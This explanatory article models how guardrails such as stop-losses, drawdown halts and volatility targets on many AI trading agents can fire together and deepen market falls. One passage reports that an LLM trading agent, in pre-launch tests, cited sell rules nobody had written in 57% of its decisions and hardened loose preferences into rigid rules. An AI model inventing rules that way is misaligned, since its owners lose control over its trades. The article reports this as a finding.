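# Correlated guardrail triggers among AI agents in market stress

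## What an agent's guardrails do, and why many can fire at once

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions with little or no human approval of each one. In finance, those actions are trades and changes to a portfolio. An agent can have guardrails, which are rules that restrict or override its actions once some condition holds. Examples are a loss limit and a freeze on new orders when prices start to swing. A guardrail's threshold is the level of loss, price or volatility (the size of recent price swings) at which it fires. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of the 2026 oversight report from the body that supervises US brokers, uses these terms in much the same way and suggests that firms consider guardrails to "limit or restrict agent behaviors, actions or decisions". A correlated trigger occurs when many agents' guardrails fire at nearly the same time because the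 agents have similar thresholds, share inputs or react to each other's trades.

Suppose a company's shares open the day at $100, and 4,000 agents hold 300 of them each, at a cost of about $100 a share. Every agent has the same rule in its code: if the loss reaches 3%, sell. Early in the afternoon a pension fund sells a large block for reasons of its own, and the price slips to $97. Within a minute the agents send orders to sell 1.2 million shares. Buyers are waiting, but only for 100,000 shares at $97.00, another 100,000 at $96.90, and so on down in ten-cent steps, so the last of the agents' shares goes for $95.90. That is below $96, where a further group of agents has a 4% limit, and they sell too. Each agent has done what its owner wanted. (An owner who was alone in having such a rule would have got out at about $97.)

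If the rule were "place no more orders" instead of "sell", the same 4,000 limits would fire in the same minute, but the agents would keep their 1.2 million shares. The price would stay near $97, though the market would lose 4,000 possible buyers.

### Order books, price impact and borrowed money

The queue of waiting buyers in that example is one half of an order book, the record an exchange keeps of standing offers to buy and sell. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) gives the usual vocabulary. The bid is the highest price any buyer offers, and the ask is the lowest price any seller will take. A limit order has a set price and waits in the book, providing liquidity by giving someone else the chance to trade. A market order consumes liquidity by taking the best prices available in the book.

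Liquidity is how much people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much, and price impact is the price change that a given amount of buying or selling causes. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates AI agents that manage clients' savings. In its model, price impact grows with the square root of the selling that the market has not yet absorbed, multiplied by current volatility. Four times the unabsorbed selling therefore moves the price twice as far, and the same sale moves it more on a volatile day than on a calm one. Unabsorbed selling shrinks as new buyers arrive, so a sale that agents spread over a week has a smaller peak effect than the same sale made in one afternoon.

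Leverage means investing with borrowed money, and collateral is what the lender can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. For a stock investor, the collateral is usually the shares. In an example from the SEC, the US securities regulator, an investor loses all $25 they put in and still owes the broker $10 plus interest. To protect themselves, brokers demand more collateral when prices fall (a margin call) and sell the investor's holdings if there is a shortfall (liquidation). According to the *margin call* entry on Investor.gov, the SEC's site for the public, a broker can sell without warning, choose which securities to sell, and change how much collateral it requires at any time. So an agent that trades with borrowed money is subject to a guardrail that can force sales, even if nobody built one into the agent.

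### Where a guardrail sits

The firmest guardrails are ordinary code between the model and the exchange. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. All of the agent's orders have to pass checks in such code. Three of its limits cap the size of positions. A stop-loss closes any position that has lost more than a set fraction of its cost. A drawdown halt blocks new positions once (W_max − W)/W_max passes a threshold, where W is the account's present value and W_max is its highest value so far. For example, an account that peaked at $10,000 and is now worth $8,500 has a drawdown of 15%. The model's output cannot switch off these checks. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a study of agents that trade options, similarly includes in its checklist a cap on size or loss, or a required human confirmation, that applies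 to every order and that the agent cannot clear.

It's hard to tell from the literature how similar these limits are from one agent to the next. According to the survey *Agentic Trading* (2026), papers often mention such mechanisms in passing but rarely specify them in enough detail to reproduce. One reason to expect builders to converge on similar limits is that simple rules seem to work. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, compared ways of closing positions in a fleet of crypto-trading agents. A fixed bracket, which closes a position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, added 39 basis points (0.39%) per position on average. But most of the fleet's trades were paper trades, filled at the live price with no price impact, so the figure doesn't account for what would happen if a few thousand 2% stops sold into the same market.

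A builder can instead write the limit into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. This is much less reliable, because the model can act on thresholds that the builder never set. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes DX Terminal Pro, an earlier deployment by the same laboratory in which 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Code enforced the maximum trade size, so a larger order could not settle, while the owners' general preferences about risk and activity went into the prompt. In tests before launch, the model turned loose numbers into rules. For example, it treated "allocate up to 33%" as a target of equal weights. Worse, in 57% of its decisions to sell, it cited rules that nobody had written. The developers reduced that share to 3% by rewording the prompt.

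A prompt can also fail to produce the guardrails its author intended. In the later fleet, the developers required the model to state, before opening a position, how far the price was from forced liquidation. The model complied in 45% of cases, but its position sizes did not change. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) argues more generally that prompt rules and trained preferences may change an agent's vocabulary without reliably changing its decisions.

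Training can also make an agent cautious without any written rule. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, to be harmless, helpful and honest, after which 98% of its answers about its own attitude to risk were risk-averse. Telling it to love risk did not easily undo the change. Mistral 7B is now old, but training can make newer models risk-averse too. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, did so deliberately, and their Gemma models learned risk aversion much more readily than their Qwen models. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) finds that some models' attitudes to risk stay consistent across several tasks, including a portfolio task.

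Much of this evidence comes from hypothetical choices, though, which are a weak guide to what an agent does with a stock that is already falling. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models the same falling prices and no news. One never traded, one mostly sold after steep falls if its position was already losing, and one often bought when its position was new. Trained caution therefore looks like a poor candidate for a threshold that all agents share, though it might be a better one for agents that run on the same model.

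Finally, someone else can stop the agent. Robinhood, a US retail broker that reported more than 150,000 agent-traded accounts by September 2026, confines each customer's agent to a separate account and lets the customer disconnect it with one tap. Robinhood (2026) also warns in its launch notice that agents' strategies may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time. A lending broker can liquidate the account's positions. A model provider can suspend its service, which stops every agent that depends on the model at the same time, whatever thresholds their owners chose.

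### What it does when it fires

A guardrail's action affects the rest of the market more than its location does. Selling guardrails, which cut risk by selling, include the stop-loss, the drawdown control and the volatility target. In Kohli's model, the drawdown control halves a client's risky holdings after a 15% drawdown and restores them once the drawdown has shrunk to 7.5%. The volatility target multiplies risky holdings by the smaller of 1 and σ\*/σ̂, where σ\* is the target and σ̂ the current volatility estimate. With a target of 12%, an estimate of 24% halves the holdings, even if the account has lost no money.

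Stopping guardrails freeze or cancel the agent's orders and leave its holdings unchanged. The same threshold can trigger a sale or a halt, and Wang and Saxena simulate a 3% loss limit both ways. A halt adds no selling, but it may hurt other traders by withdrawing offers to buy. Suppose half of the waiting buyers in the opening example were agents too, and their guardrails cancelled their orders as the price fell. The book would then hold 50,000 shares at each step instead of 100,000, and selling the same 1.2 million shares would push the price to $94.70.

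Some guardrails stop agents from buying even though nobody designed them to. In one of Wang and Saxena's set-ups, each agent starts with 300 shares under a cap of 300, so it cannot buy the dip even if its model decides to. The agent in *Beyond Forecasting* has both a stop-loss and a drawdown halt. In a bad enough fall, the stop-loss sells and the halt blocks all buying, which is sensible for the account but among the least helpful combinations for the market.

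The remaining option is to hand the decision to a human. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA executive's account of what US brokers are trying out, says trade execution agents operate with varying levels of human oversight, and Robinhood has agents preview orders with customers "when appropriate". Until the human answers, such a rule works as a halt. The human then decides what happens next, but it isn't obvious that different owners would decide differently. In Kohli's model, clients are more likely to consult their agents after a large market move, so thousands of owners could face the same question on the same afternoon.

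### Why many fire at once

Similar thresholds are the most obvious reason guardrails fire together, but they aren't enough on their own, because agents that bought at different prices reach the same percentage loss at different market prices. Suppose two agents each sell after a 15% drawdown, and one bought a fund at $100 while the other bought it at $90. When the fund falls to $84, the first agent is down 16% and has sold, while the second is down less than 7% and does nothing.

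Agents may also share an input, such as one price feed or one volatility estimate, but this need not make them act together either. If two agents read the same volatility estimate and their targets are 10% and 20%, a rise in the estimate from 9% to 15% makes only the agent with the 10% target sell. DX Terminal Pro provides evidence on a larger scale, though about the model's own decisions rather than guardrails. Its agents ran on one model, read the same market data and did not communicate. In the largest wave of selling that Barton and colleagues describe, they made 438 sales of one token with a median gap of 9.5 seconds. Yet 92.9% of all trades fell in five-minute windows in which agents both bought and sold the same token, which the researchers attribute to the agents' different settings, holdings and instructions. I would not rely heavily on that number, because a window with 400 sales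 and a single purchase counts as two-sided.

Finally, when agents share thresholds and inputs, how often they check their limits determines whether their guardrails fire in the same minute or over several weeks. Frequent checks alone are not enough, since two agents that check every second will rarely fire together if one watches oil and the other a bank's shares. In Kohli's model, every AI agent runs its risk check daily. The older automated advisers used for comparison review each client once every 21 trading days on a staggered schedule, so only about one client in 21 can react on any given day. The agents in the later crypto fleet woke every 15 minutes, 30 minutes, hour or four hours. Barton and colleagues found that identical agents on schedules only 15 minutes apart could end up with quite different results, in one pair a loss of $88 and a gain of $21.

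These matches don't have to be exact, because sales triggered at one threshold can push the price to the next. In the opening example, the 4% limits were triggered only because the agents with 3% limits had already sold.

### Shared limits without shared opinions

Correlated triggers differ from herding, in which traders come to hold the same view or copy one another. Two agents might disagree about a chipmaker, with one expecting the shares to double and holding a lot of them, and the other thinking them overpriced and owning a broad index fund. If both have a 15% drawdown limit on the whole account and the market falls far enough, both sell despite their disagreement. Herding can also happen without guardrails. On the third day of DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour, a rush to buy that loss limits don't explain.

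Kohli models shared views and synchronized automation as separate channels. Views in that model mostly move money between assets, so agreement causes crowding in particular securities. A drawdown cut moves money out of all risky assets and into cash, which pushes down the whole market. This contrast partly reflects the model's design, which allows views to cause only small departures from each client's long-term allocation. A real agent that turned pessimistic about everything could sell everything. The two channels are also harder to separate when an AI model decides for itself to sell a stock because its price has dropped, since that decision is partly an opinion about the stock and partly an unwritten loss limit. The distinction still matters for remedies, because giving agents different AI models might vary their opinions but would not change a 15% limit in the code around them.

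### The Bank of England's question

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, argued to other central bankers in June 2026 that AI agents could amplify volatility in stress if they respond alike to the same prompts or triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones (*Agents of change*, 2026). Regulators would then have to consider not only whether each firm uses its models well, but also whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do.

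Breeden raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, such as kill switches or circuit breakers (exchange rules that pause trading for everyone), in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. Guardrails can also trigger together when no model is faulty. In the opening example, every agent works as its owner specified, so a supervisor who inspected the agents one at a time would find nothing wrong. The Bank, the Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are experimenting with simulations to learn which features of an agent's design could drive herding. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research for now, but that this could change quickly. The Robinhood retail accounts that Wang and Saxena mention already let agents place trades.

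## Theory: what happens when many traders share a limit

Suppose 100 agents hold the same stock, and each sells one unit once the price has fallen by that agent's threshold amount. Each sale lowers the price by 0.05% of its starting value, so the whole group can lower it by 5%. An outside shock, such as bad news, starts the fall. How far the price falls depends on the size of that shock and how the thresholds are distributed.

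In case A, every threshold is at 5%. A 4% shock triggers nobody, so the fall stops at 4%, but a 5% shock triggers everybody and the price ends 10% down.

In case B, the agents' thresholds are spaced 0.1 points apart, from 2.1% to 12%. A 4% shock now triggers the 20 agents with thresholds of 4% or less. Their sales deepen the fall to 5%, which triggers ten more agents, whose sales deepen it to 5.5%, and so on in shrinking steps until the fall stops just short of 6%. A 5% shock leads to a fall of just under 8%.

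In case C, the thresholds are closer together, spaced every 0.04 percentage points from 2.04% to 6%. A shock of only 2.04% triggers one agent. Its sale takes the fall to 2.09%, past the next threshold at 2.08%. The second agent's sale takes the fall to 2.14%, past the third threshold at 2.12%. After each sale, the fall is still large enough to trigger the next agent, so all 100 agents sell and the price ends down 7.04%.

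| Initial shock | A: all thresholds at 5% | B: 2.1% to 12% | C: 2.04% to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.04% | 2.04% | 2.04% | 7.04% |
| 4% | 4% | 5.95% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 7.95% | 10% |
| 7% | 12% | 11.95% | 12% |

Spreading out the thresholds can therefore make small shocks worse. B makes the 5% shock milder than A does but the 4% shock worse, because agents with tight limits sell in a fall that would have triggered nobody in A. C is worse than A for small shocks and no better for large ones. The thresholds in C span only 4 points, less than the 5 points by which the group can move the price, so each sale pushes the price to the next threshold. In B they span 10 points, so the selling stops before every agent is triggered, unless the shock is very large.

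### The same arithmetic in a crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) analyzes this problem for riots, strikes and other situations in which each person's choice depends on how many others have already made it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

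The same change works in the market. If the agent in case C with a threshold of 2.08% is given one of 2.12%, the 2.04% shock causes only one sale, and the fall stops at 2.09% instead of 7.04%. But this gives very little protection, because a shock of 2.07% is enough for the fall to reach 2.12%, and then all 100 agents sell.

Granovetter writes F(x) for the share of people whose threshold is at or below x. If a share r of the crowd is rioting now, a share F(r) will be rioting at the next step, and the riot stops growing where F(r) = r. Similarly, for the 100 agents, the next fall equals the shock plus 5 × F(current fall), since the price drops 5 points if everyone sells.

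Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 people. When the curve is narrow, hardly anyone riots. As the curve widens, the number of rioters rises slowly to about six, jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2, and then falls slowly towards 50. A 4% shock to the agents gives a similar pattern. There are no sales when the limits are bunched together (A), a full cascade when they are moderately spread (C), and a partial one when they are widely spread (B). A regulator who knew only the average loss limit could not predict which of these would happen.

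Even the full distribution of thresholds may not be enough to predict what a group will do. Granovetter considers a city whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 99%, and draws crowds of 100 people from it at random. In 37% of these crowds, nobody has a threshold of zero. In another 14%, one person does, but nobody has a threshold of 1% and so nobody joins in. About half the crowds therefore produce at most one rioter, though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Similarly, one population of agents might get through a 3% fall on Monday but sell everything after the same fall on Thursday, only because different agents happened to own the stock.

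### Loop gain and the critical share

The loop gain κ is how much further triggered selling lowers the price for each point the price falls. In case B, a further one-point fall crosses ten thresholds, and the ten resulting sales lower the price by another half point, so κ = 0.5. In case C, a further one-point fall crosses 25 thresholds, so κ = 1.25.

If an outside shock lowers the price by Δ, the selling it triggers lowers the price by a further κΔ. That second fall triggers selling that lowers the price by κ²Δ, and so on. When κ is below 1, the total is

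Δ(1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + …) = Δ/(1 − κ).

| Loop gain κ | Multiplier 1/(1 − κ) | Final fall after a 2% shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 40% |

When κ is 1 or more, each round of selling is at least as large as the one before, and the cascade ends only when the agents have nothing left to sell or something else stops it. In case C it ends because there are only 100 agents.

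The multiplier applies only where there are thresholds to cross. In case B, the first 2 points of a fall trigger nobody, so a 4% shock ends in a fall of about 6% rather than 8%. Beyond that, increasing the shock from 4% to 5% deepens the final fall by 2 points, as κ = 0.5 implies. The multiplier also rises steeply as κ approaches 1. Raising κ from 0.2 to 0.5 adds 0.75 to the multiplier, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 15, so a small error in estimating a high κ changes the forecast greatly.

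Kohli breaks the loop gain down into quantities that someone could try to measure:

κ = πελα/D.

Here α is the agents' share of the market, π is the fraction of the agents' wealth that follows a selling rule, and ε is how much the rule sells per unit of price fall. λ/D is the price fall that each unit of selling causes, which is smaller in a deeper market. Setting κ = 1 gives the critical share, α\* = D/(πελ), at which a cascade stops dying out on its own.

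For a rule that sells in proportion to losses, ε = (m − 1)e, where e is the share of the account in risky assets and m is how many dollars the rule cuts from its target holding of risky assets for each dollar lost. Take a $100 account with $60 in stocks and m = 3. A 10% fall in stocks costs the account $6, so the target falls by $18. The holding has already shrunk by $6, so the agent sells only $12. Kohli points out that ignoring this passive shrinkage overstates the loop gain.

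That account has an ε of 1.2. If 80% of agents' wealth followed such a rule, and selling 1% of the market lowered prices by 5%, the critical share would be 1/(0.8 × 1.2 × 5), or about 21%. These inputs are invented, and halving any one of them doubles the answer. Since κ = α/α\*, agents with half the critical share already double a shock. In Kohli's simulated market, the estimated loop gain is far below this level, reaching only 0.06 even with linear price impact and a selling rule on every agent.

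### Why a cascade can stop by itself

With linear impact, the hundredth sale moves the price as much as the first, but with the square-root impact in Kohli's main model, each further sale moves it less. For example, if n sales lower the price by 0.5√n points, 100 sales still lower it by 5 points in total, but the first lowers it by half a point and the hundredth by only about 0.025.

If case C had additional agents at 6.04%, 6.08% and so on without end, a 2.04% shock would set off a cascade that never stopped under linear impact. Under square-root impact, the cascade would stop after 157 sales, with the price down about 8.3%. The early sales push the price far past the next agent's threshold. After roughly 39 sales, each sale moves the price by less than the 0.04 percentage points between thresholds, so the gap shrinks until the price no longer reaches the next threshold.

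Concave impact keeps the cascade finite, but a 2.04% shock still leads to an 8.3% fall. The first few sales move the price more than they would under linear impact. Kohli's price impact also grows with volatility, which raises the loop gain in turbulent markets. Limits that tighten with volatility would raise it further. The square-root rule is also an assumption about how other traders behave. If waiting buyers cancel their orders as the price falls, later sales could move the price more than earlier ones.

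### Selling before the limit

The agents so far mechanically wait for their thresholds, but a trader who thinks ahead may act sooner. *Liquidity Black Holes* (Morris and Shin, 2004) models short-term traders who each have a loss limit that the others don't know. The buyers are risk-averse long-term investors, so they will take on more of the asset only at a lower price.

In case A, the price is down 4% and every limit is at 5%. Suppose the agents can now choose to sell early, and that if they all hold, the price partly recovers and each gains one point. If 20 sell, the fall reaches 5%, which triggers the other 80 limits, and the price ends 9% down. Those 80 agents sell at about 7% down on average, 3 points worse than if they had sold immediately. An agent should hold only if it thinks the chance of such a sell-off is below one in four.

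Once the price has fallen 4.9%, the possible gain and loss have barely changed, but two early sales are enough to start a rush, where it took 20 before. Each agent can see this, and can see that the others see it. The greater chance of a rush gives each agent a stronger reason to sell first, which makes a rush even more likely. Morris and Shin compare the payoffs to those of a bank run, in which depositors withdraw money because they expect others to.

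This reasoning seems to allow two outcomes at the same price, one where everyone holds and one where everyone sells. Morris and Shin narrow these to one using global games, a technique in which each player has slightly different private information. A trader about to hit their limit sells whatever the others do. A trader slightly further from their limit knows that such traders probably exist, so they sell too, and the same reasoning extends to traders with progressively more room. At the other extreme, a trader very far from their limit holds whatever the others do, which reassures traders with slightly less room. The two chains of reasoning meet at one trigger point, where the run begins.

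The model predicts that prices fall sharply and then rebound sharply around the run. That makes sense if traders are selling because of their limits and not because they have learned something bad about the asset, since buyers then have a reason to buy, which brings the price back up.

Bleck (2009), in *Disclosure and trading games in financial markets*, derives a similar run from traders' uncertainty about how liquid the market is. The traders have loss limits and sell for fear that others will sell first, which leaves all of them worse off. Bleck argues that strong enough financial links between the traders can prevent the run. Plausibly, a trader who shares in its rivals' losses gains less by selling first, although links between institutions are usually seen as a risk.

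A stop-loss in code fires at 5% whether or not a rush is coming. But the AI model that decides the agent's other trades might sell at 4% because it predicts that other agents' stop-losses will fire. If many models did so, a regulator who read the limits in the code would overestimate how far the price had to fall before the selling began.

### Speed, shared data and the decision to run

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, also use a global game, and ask what changes when some of the investors are AI systems. They treat an AI system as a rational agent that maximises whatever objective it has. Each investor chooses either to run, by selling or withdrawing money, or to stay. The system's resilience is θ, and a crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ. Running pays 0. Staying always costs c and earns b only if there is no crisis,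 so its net payoff is b − c without a crisis and −c with one.

An investor on the borderline treats every share of other investors running, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. The chance of avoiding a crisis then equals the system's resilience, θ, so staying is worth θb − c, which is zero when θ = c/b. With b = 10 and c = 4, the system suffers a run whenever its resilience is below 0.4. The result depends on strategic complementarity, where each investor who runs makes running a better choice for the others.

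More accurate information makes investors' behaviour closer to all-or-nothing, without moving this crisis threshold. Above the threshold, fewer investors run by mistake, so AI dampens small shocks, but below it fewer stay by mistake, so runs are more complete.

If shared information is precise enough compared with what each investor knows privately, the game can have several equilibria. The same economic conditions might then lead to calm or to a run, depending on how investors expect each other to read the shared information. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to be prone to this because these systems train on overlapping data and have similar designs and objectives. That is an assumption of the model, and the two-sided trading among DX Terminal Pro's agents is a reason to be careful with it.

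For speed, the model supposes that an AI system that tries to run always gets out, while a human succeeds only with probability p. If a share μ of investors are AI systems, the crisis threshold becomes

θ\* = (c/b)[(1 − μ)p + μ].

If c/b stays at 0.4 and half of human attempts to exit fail, the threshold is 0.2 with only human investors, 0.3 when AI replaces half of them, and 0.4 when AI replaces them all. A system with a resilience of 0.25 would be safe in the all-human market but would suffer a run in the mixed one, because fewer exit attempts would fail.

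That formula is not specific to AI, since better trading software for humans would also raise p and have the same effect. Speed enters only as a chance of getting out, and the equations do not include time. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore base their claim that crises could unfold in minutes or hours instead of days or weeks on a broader argument about how quickly AI systems can analyse and trade. Overall, they conclude that AI will probably lower day-to-day volatility and make extreme events worse.

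The model also gives traders who run a payoff of 0 however many others run. This is generous, because latecomers in a real sell-off get worse prices. That can strengthen the incentive to sell early, but it also tempts some traders to wait for a recovery. A coded guardrail does not weigh payoffs at all. It won't sell early at 3% out of panic, but a central bank's promise of support at 5% won't stop it from selling either, unless the promise moves the price.

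### Shared signals or forced selling

Correlated selling can also come from shared errors in how AI systems value assets. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models AI investors whose estimates of an asset's value share part of their error. If the shared error makes their estimates too low, they sell together and the price falls. The lower price reduces the asset's underlying value, for instance because credit becomes more expensive or collateral loses value. The systems then retrain on the new data, and their estimates become more pessimistic.

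Their multiplier has the same form as the one above, 1/(1 − r), with r = φρβ/λ′. Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, ρ is how strongly the errors are correlated, β is how strongly prices feed back into underlying value, and λ′ is price impact. If β is zero, the multiplier is 1, so correlated errors make prices more volatile but don't amplify shocks. As in the threshold example, agents that share a mistaken forecast can cause one fall together, but a cascade occurs only if the fall itself causes more selling.

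Meng and Chen estimate that the mechanism makes losses in extreme events 18% to 54% larger. I give this range little weight because of how their model treats market depth. In their account, AI adoption erodes depth, which makes risk grow faster than adoption. But their measure of price impact, defined as the inverse of depth, falls as adoption rises, which means the market gets deeper. They also divide by price impact, so amplification is greatest in a market where trades barely move the price. In Kohli's formula, a larger price impact raises the loop gain. This is much easier to justify, because the further each sale pushes the price, the more limits it reaches.

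Their proposal for distinguishing common signals from leverage in real data is more useful. It measures how much returns differ within pairs of institutions that both use AI, in calm periods and in stressed ones. If common signals drive the selling, AI users make the same mistakes in both periods, and the ratio of stressed to calm dispersion should be about 1. If leverage drives it, institutions unwind their positions at different speeds under stress, and the ratio should rise above 1.

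Meng and Chen apply this test to US institutions' quarterly holdings reports from 2013 to 2024. The ratio is significantly above 1 for institutions that don't disclose using AI (1.41), but not for those that do (1.08). This is consistent with common signals, but the evidence is weak. As they acknowledge, the sample has few crisis quarters, and a test with little data often misses a real difference. Quarterly reports would also miss a cascade in which agents sold and bought back within a few days.

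Guardrails also complicate the test. If every agent has the same limit, as in case A, they all end up in cash and their returns become more alike under stress, which would push the ratio below 1. If their limits are spread out, as in case B, some have sold and others haven't, which would push the ratio above 1 even without leverage. So the agents could have correlated guardrails even if the ratio is high, and a ratio near 1 would not establish that they share signals.

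### Will buyers step in?

The 100-agent example assumes that nobody buys more when the price becomes attractive. If bargain hunters absorb part of every sale, so that each sale lowers the price by 0.03 points rather than 0.05, the loop gain in case C drops from 1.25 to 0.75. The 2.04% shock then triggers only one sale, and the price falls by 2.07% in total instead of 7.04%. So a fairly modest response from buyers prevents the cascade, at least for a shock of this size.

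Buyers can respond only if they have the money. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2009) studies dealers, firms that borrow money to buy when others want to sell. When dealers lose money, they trade less and the market becomes less liquid. Lenders may then demand more collateral, as they did in the days after the stock market crash of October 1987. These demands, and further losses on what the dealers already own, leave them with even less money to trade. The dealers best placed to stop a cascade can therefore run short of funds because of it.

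Stopping guardrails can also amplify or dampen the fall, depending on whether they halt buyers or sellers. Suppose the buyers in case B include many AI agents whose guardrails stop them from trading as the price drops, so that each sale lowers the price by 0.1 points instead of 0.05. The loop gain doubles from 0.5 to 1, and a 4% shock that would have ended just short of 6% now triggers all 100 sellers and ends at 14%. If instead every second one of the 100 sellers halts at its threshold rather than selling, the loop gain halves to 0.25 and the same shock ends at 4.65%.

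### What if others know the limits?

Another assumption is that outsiders don't know where the thresholds are, or can't use that knowledge. In *Predatory Trading* (2005), Brunnermeier and Pedersen observe that other traders may know that users of stop-losses and similar strategies will have to sell when the price drops. In case A, say the stock started at $100 and has stopped falling at $96. A trader who knows the agents' limit could borrow 20 units and sell them at an average of $95.50, taking the price to $95. That triggers all 100 agents, whose sales drive the price to $90, so their shared limit turns a 4% fall into a 10% fall. The trader can then buy the 20 units back at about $90.50, for a profit of roughly $5 on each.

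Knowledge of the limits can also protect the market. An investor who knows that the selling is mechanical, and that nothing has happened to the company, has good reason to place bids at $94 and wait. If enough investors do so, the price never gets to $90 and the predator loses money. But when traders can't tell how much of the selling is mechanical, they may take it for bad news and hold back. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite Gennotte and Leland's finding that a market can become fragile when traders don't know how much selling comes from portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling stocks as they fall. Kohli leaves both patient buyers and predators out of the model and says that they could either dampen the agents' selling or trade ahead of it. So theory alone doesn't settle whether publishing agents' limits would make markets safer. That probably depends on whether the patient buyers have more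 money than the predators at the time.

### How large are the agents?

These effects matter little if the agents are small. If each of the 100 agents were a tenth of its size, each sale would move the price by 0.005 points. In case A, all the limits would still fire at the same moment, but the 5% shock would end at 5.5% instead of 10%. In case C, the 2.04% shock would trigger only one sale.

Kohli notes that trading by AI agents on behalf of clients does not yet exist at scale, and varies the agents' share of the market instead of estimating it. For a large US stock today, the loop gain from AI agents' guardrails is therefore probably close to zero. But the relevant share is the agents' share of trading in a particular asset at a particular moment, not their share of the whole stock market. A few thousand agents that would make up a tiny part of the trading in a large company's stock at midday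 could dominate trading in a small cryptocurrency, or in a thinly traded stock late in the evening, when there are few other buyers.

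## Risk limits that tighten as markets fall

Unlike the fixed loss limits in the previous section, many professional risk limits change with how volatile the market has recently been. Volatility usually rises when prices fall, so these limits make people sell in falling markets and let them buy more in rising ones. Economists call such rules procyclical because they amplify both the falls and the rises.

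The best-known example uses value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability. Suppose a bank gives a trader a one-day 99% VaR limit of $10 million, so the chance of losing more than $10 million tomorrow has to stay at or below 1%. If returns follow a bell curve, losses of more than 2.33 standard deviations happen on about 1% of days. With daily volatility of 1%, the trader can therefore hold

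$10 million / (2.33 × 1%) ≈ $429 million.

If estimated volatility rises to 2%, the maximum drops to about $215 million. A trader who was at the limit then has to sell half the portfolio. If the estimate falls to 0.5% instead, the trader can hold $858 million. A long calm period lets traders build up positions that they will have to sell when volatility rises again.

### How one bad day changes the estimate

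Nobody observes volatility directly, so the limit depends on an estimate. A common method is an exponentially weighted average, which updates the estimate σ every day from that day's return r:

σ²(new) = 0.94 × σ²(old) + 0.06 × r².

The 0.94 is called the decay factor. J.P. Morgan popularized this value in the 1990s, and it remains a common default. Suppose estimated daily volatility is 1% and the market falls 5% in a day. The new σ² is 0.94 × 1 + 0.06 × 25 = 2.44, so estimated volatility rises to about 1.56%. An agent that targets 1% daily volatility would then multiply its holdings by 1/1.56, selling about 36% of them.

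Every agent that uses this default and was holding as much as its target allowed sells on the same day. The estimate doesn't depend on purchase prices, which keep many stop-losses from triggering together. If agents can borrow to reach their targets, they all sell 36%, whether their target is 1% or 2%. If they can't borrow, as in Kohli's model, those with a 2% target sell nothing.

The agents buy back much more slowly than they sell. If daily swings return to 1% straight after the fall, it takes about 11 trading days for half the extra variance (σ² above its old level) to fade, and by then the agents hold 76% of their holdings before the fall. If the market falls another 5% on the second day, perhaps because of the agents' own sales, their volatility estimate reaches 1.95% and their holdings drop to 51%.

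Because the formula squares the return, a 5% rise would also make the agents sell 36%, which would dampen the rally. Volatility targets are procyclical mainly because large, clustered price moves are more common in falling markets than in rising ones.

### When everyone has the same kind of limit

A risk manager who calculates VaR from past prices in effect treats volatility as unaffected by the firm's own trading. That is reasonable for one small trader. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, examined what happens when traders' own reactions move prices. They simulated the same market with and without a VaR limit. With the limit, prices were lower on average and more volatile, and liquidity was lower. All these effects were strongest in crises. A related paper, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, reports deeper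 and longer price troughs.

The limit isn't harmful all the time, though. In a later model by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, financial firms care only about profit, but their VaR may not exceed their capital. They trade with value investors, who buy more as the price falls. The resulting volatility is

σ = σ₀ × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w),

where σ₀ is the volatility without any financial firms, w is the size of the value investors relative to the firms' capital, and Ei is a standard function called the exponential integral. Danielsson and colleagues set σ₀ at 40% a year. At w = 1, the formula gives a volatility of 28%, because the firms have enough capital to absorb shocks. If they lose two-thirds of that capital, w rises to 3 and volatility to 59%, because each fall now forces them to sell. If they lose all of it, volatility returns to 40%, since they have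 nothing left to sell.

The same risk limit can accompany an unusually calm market and, after some losses, an unusually volatile one. A few quiet years with thousands of agents operating under guardrails would therefore be weak evidence that the guardrails are safe.

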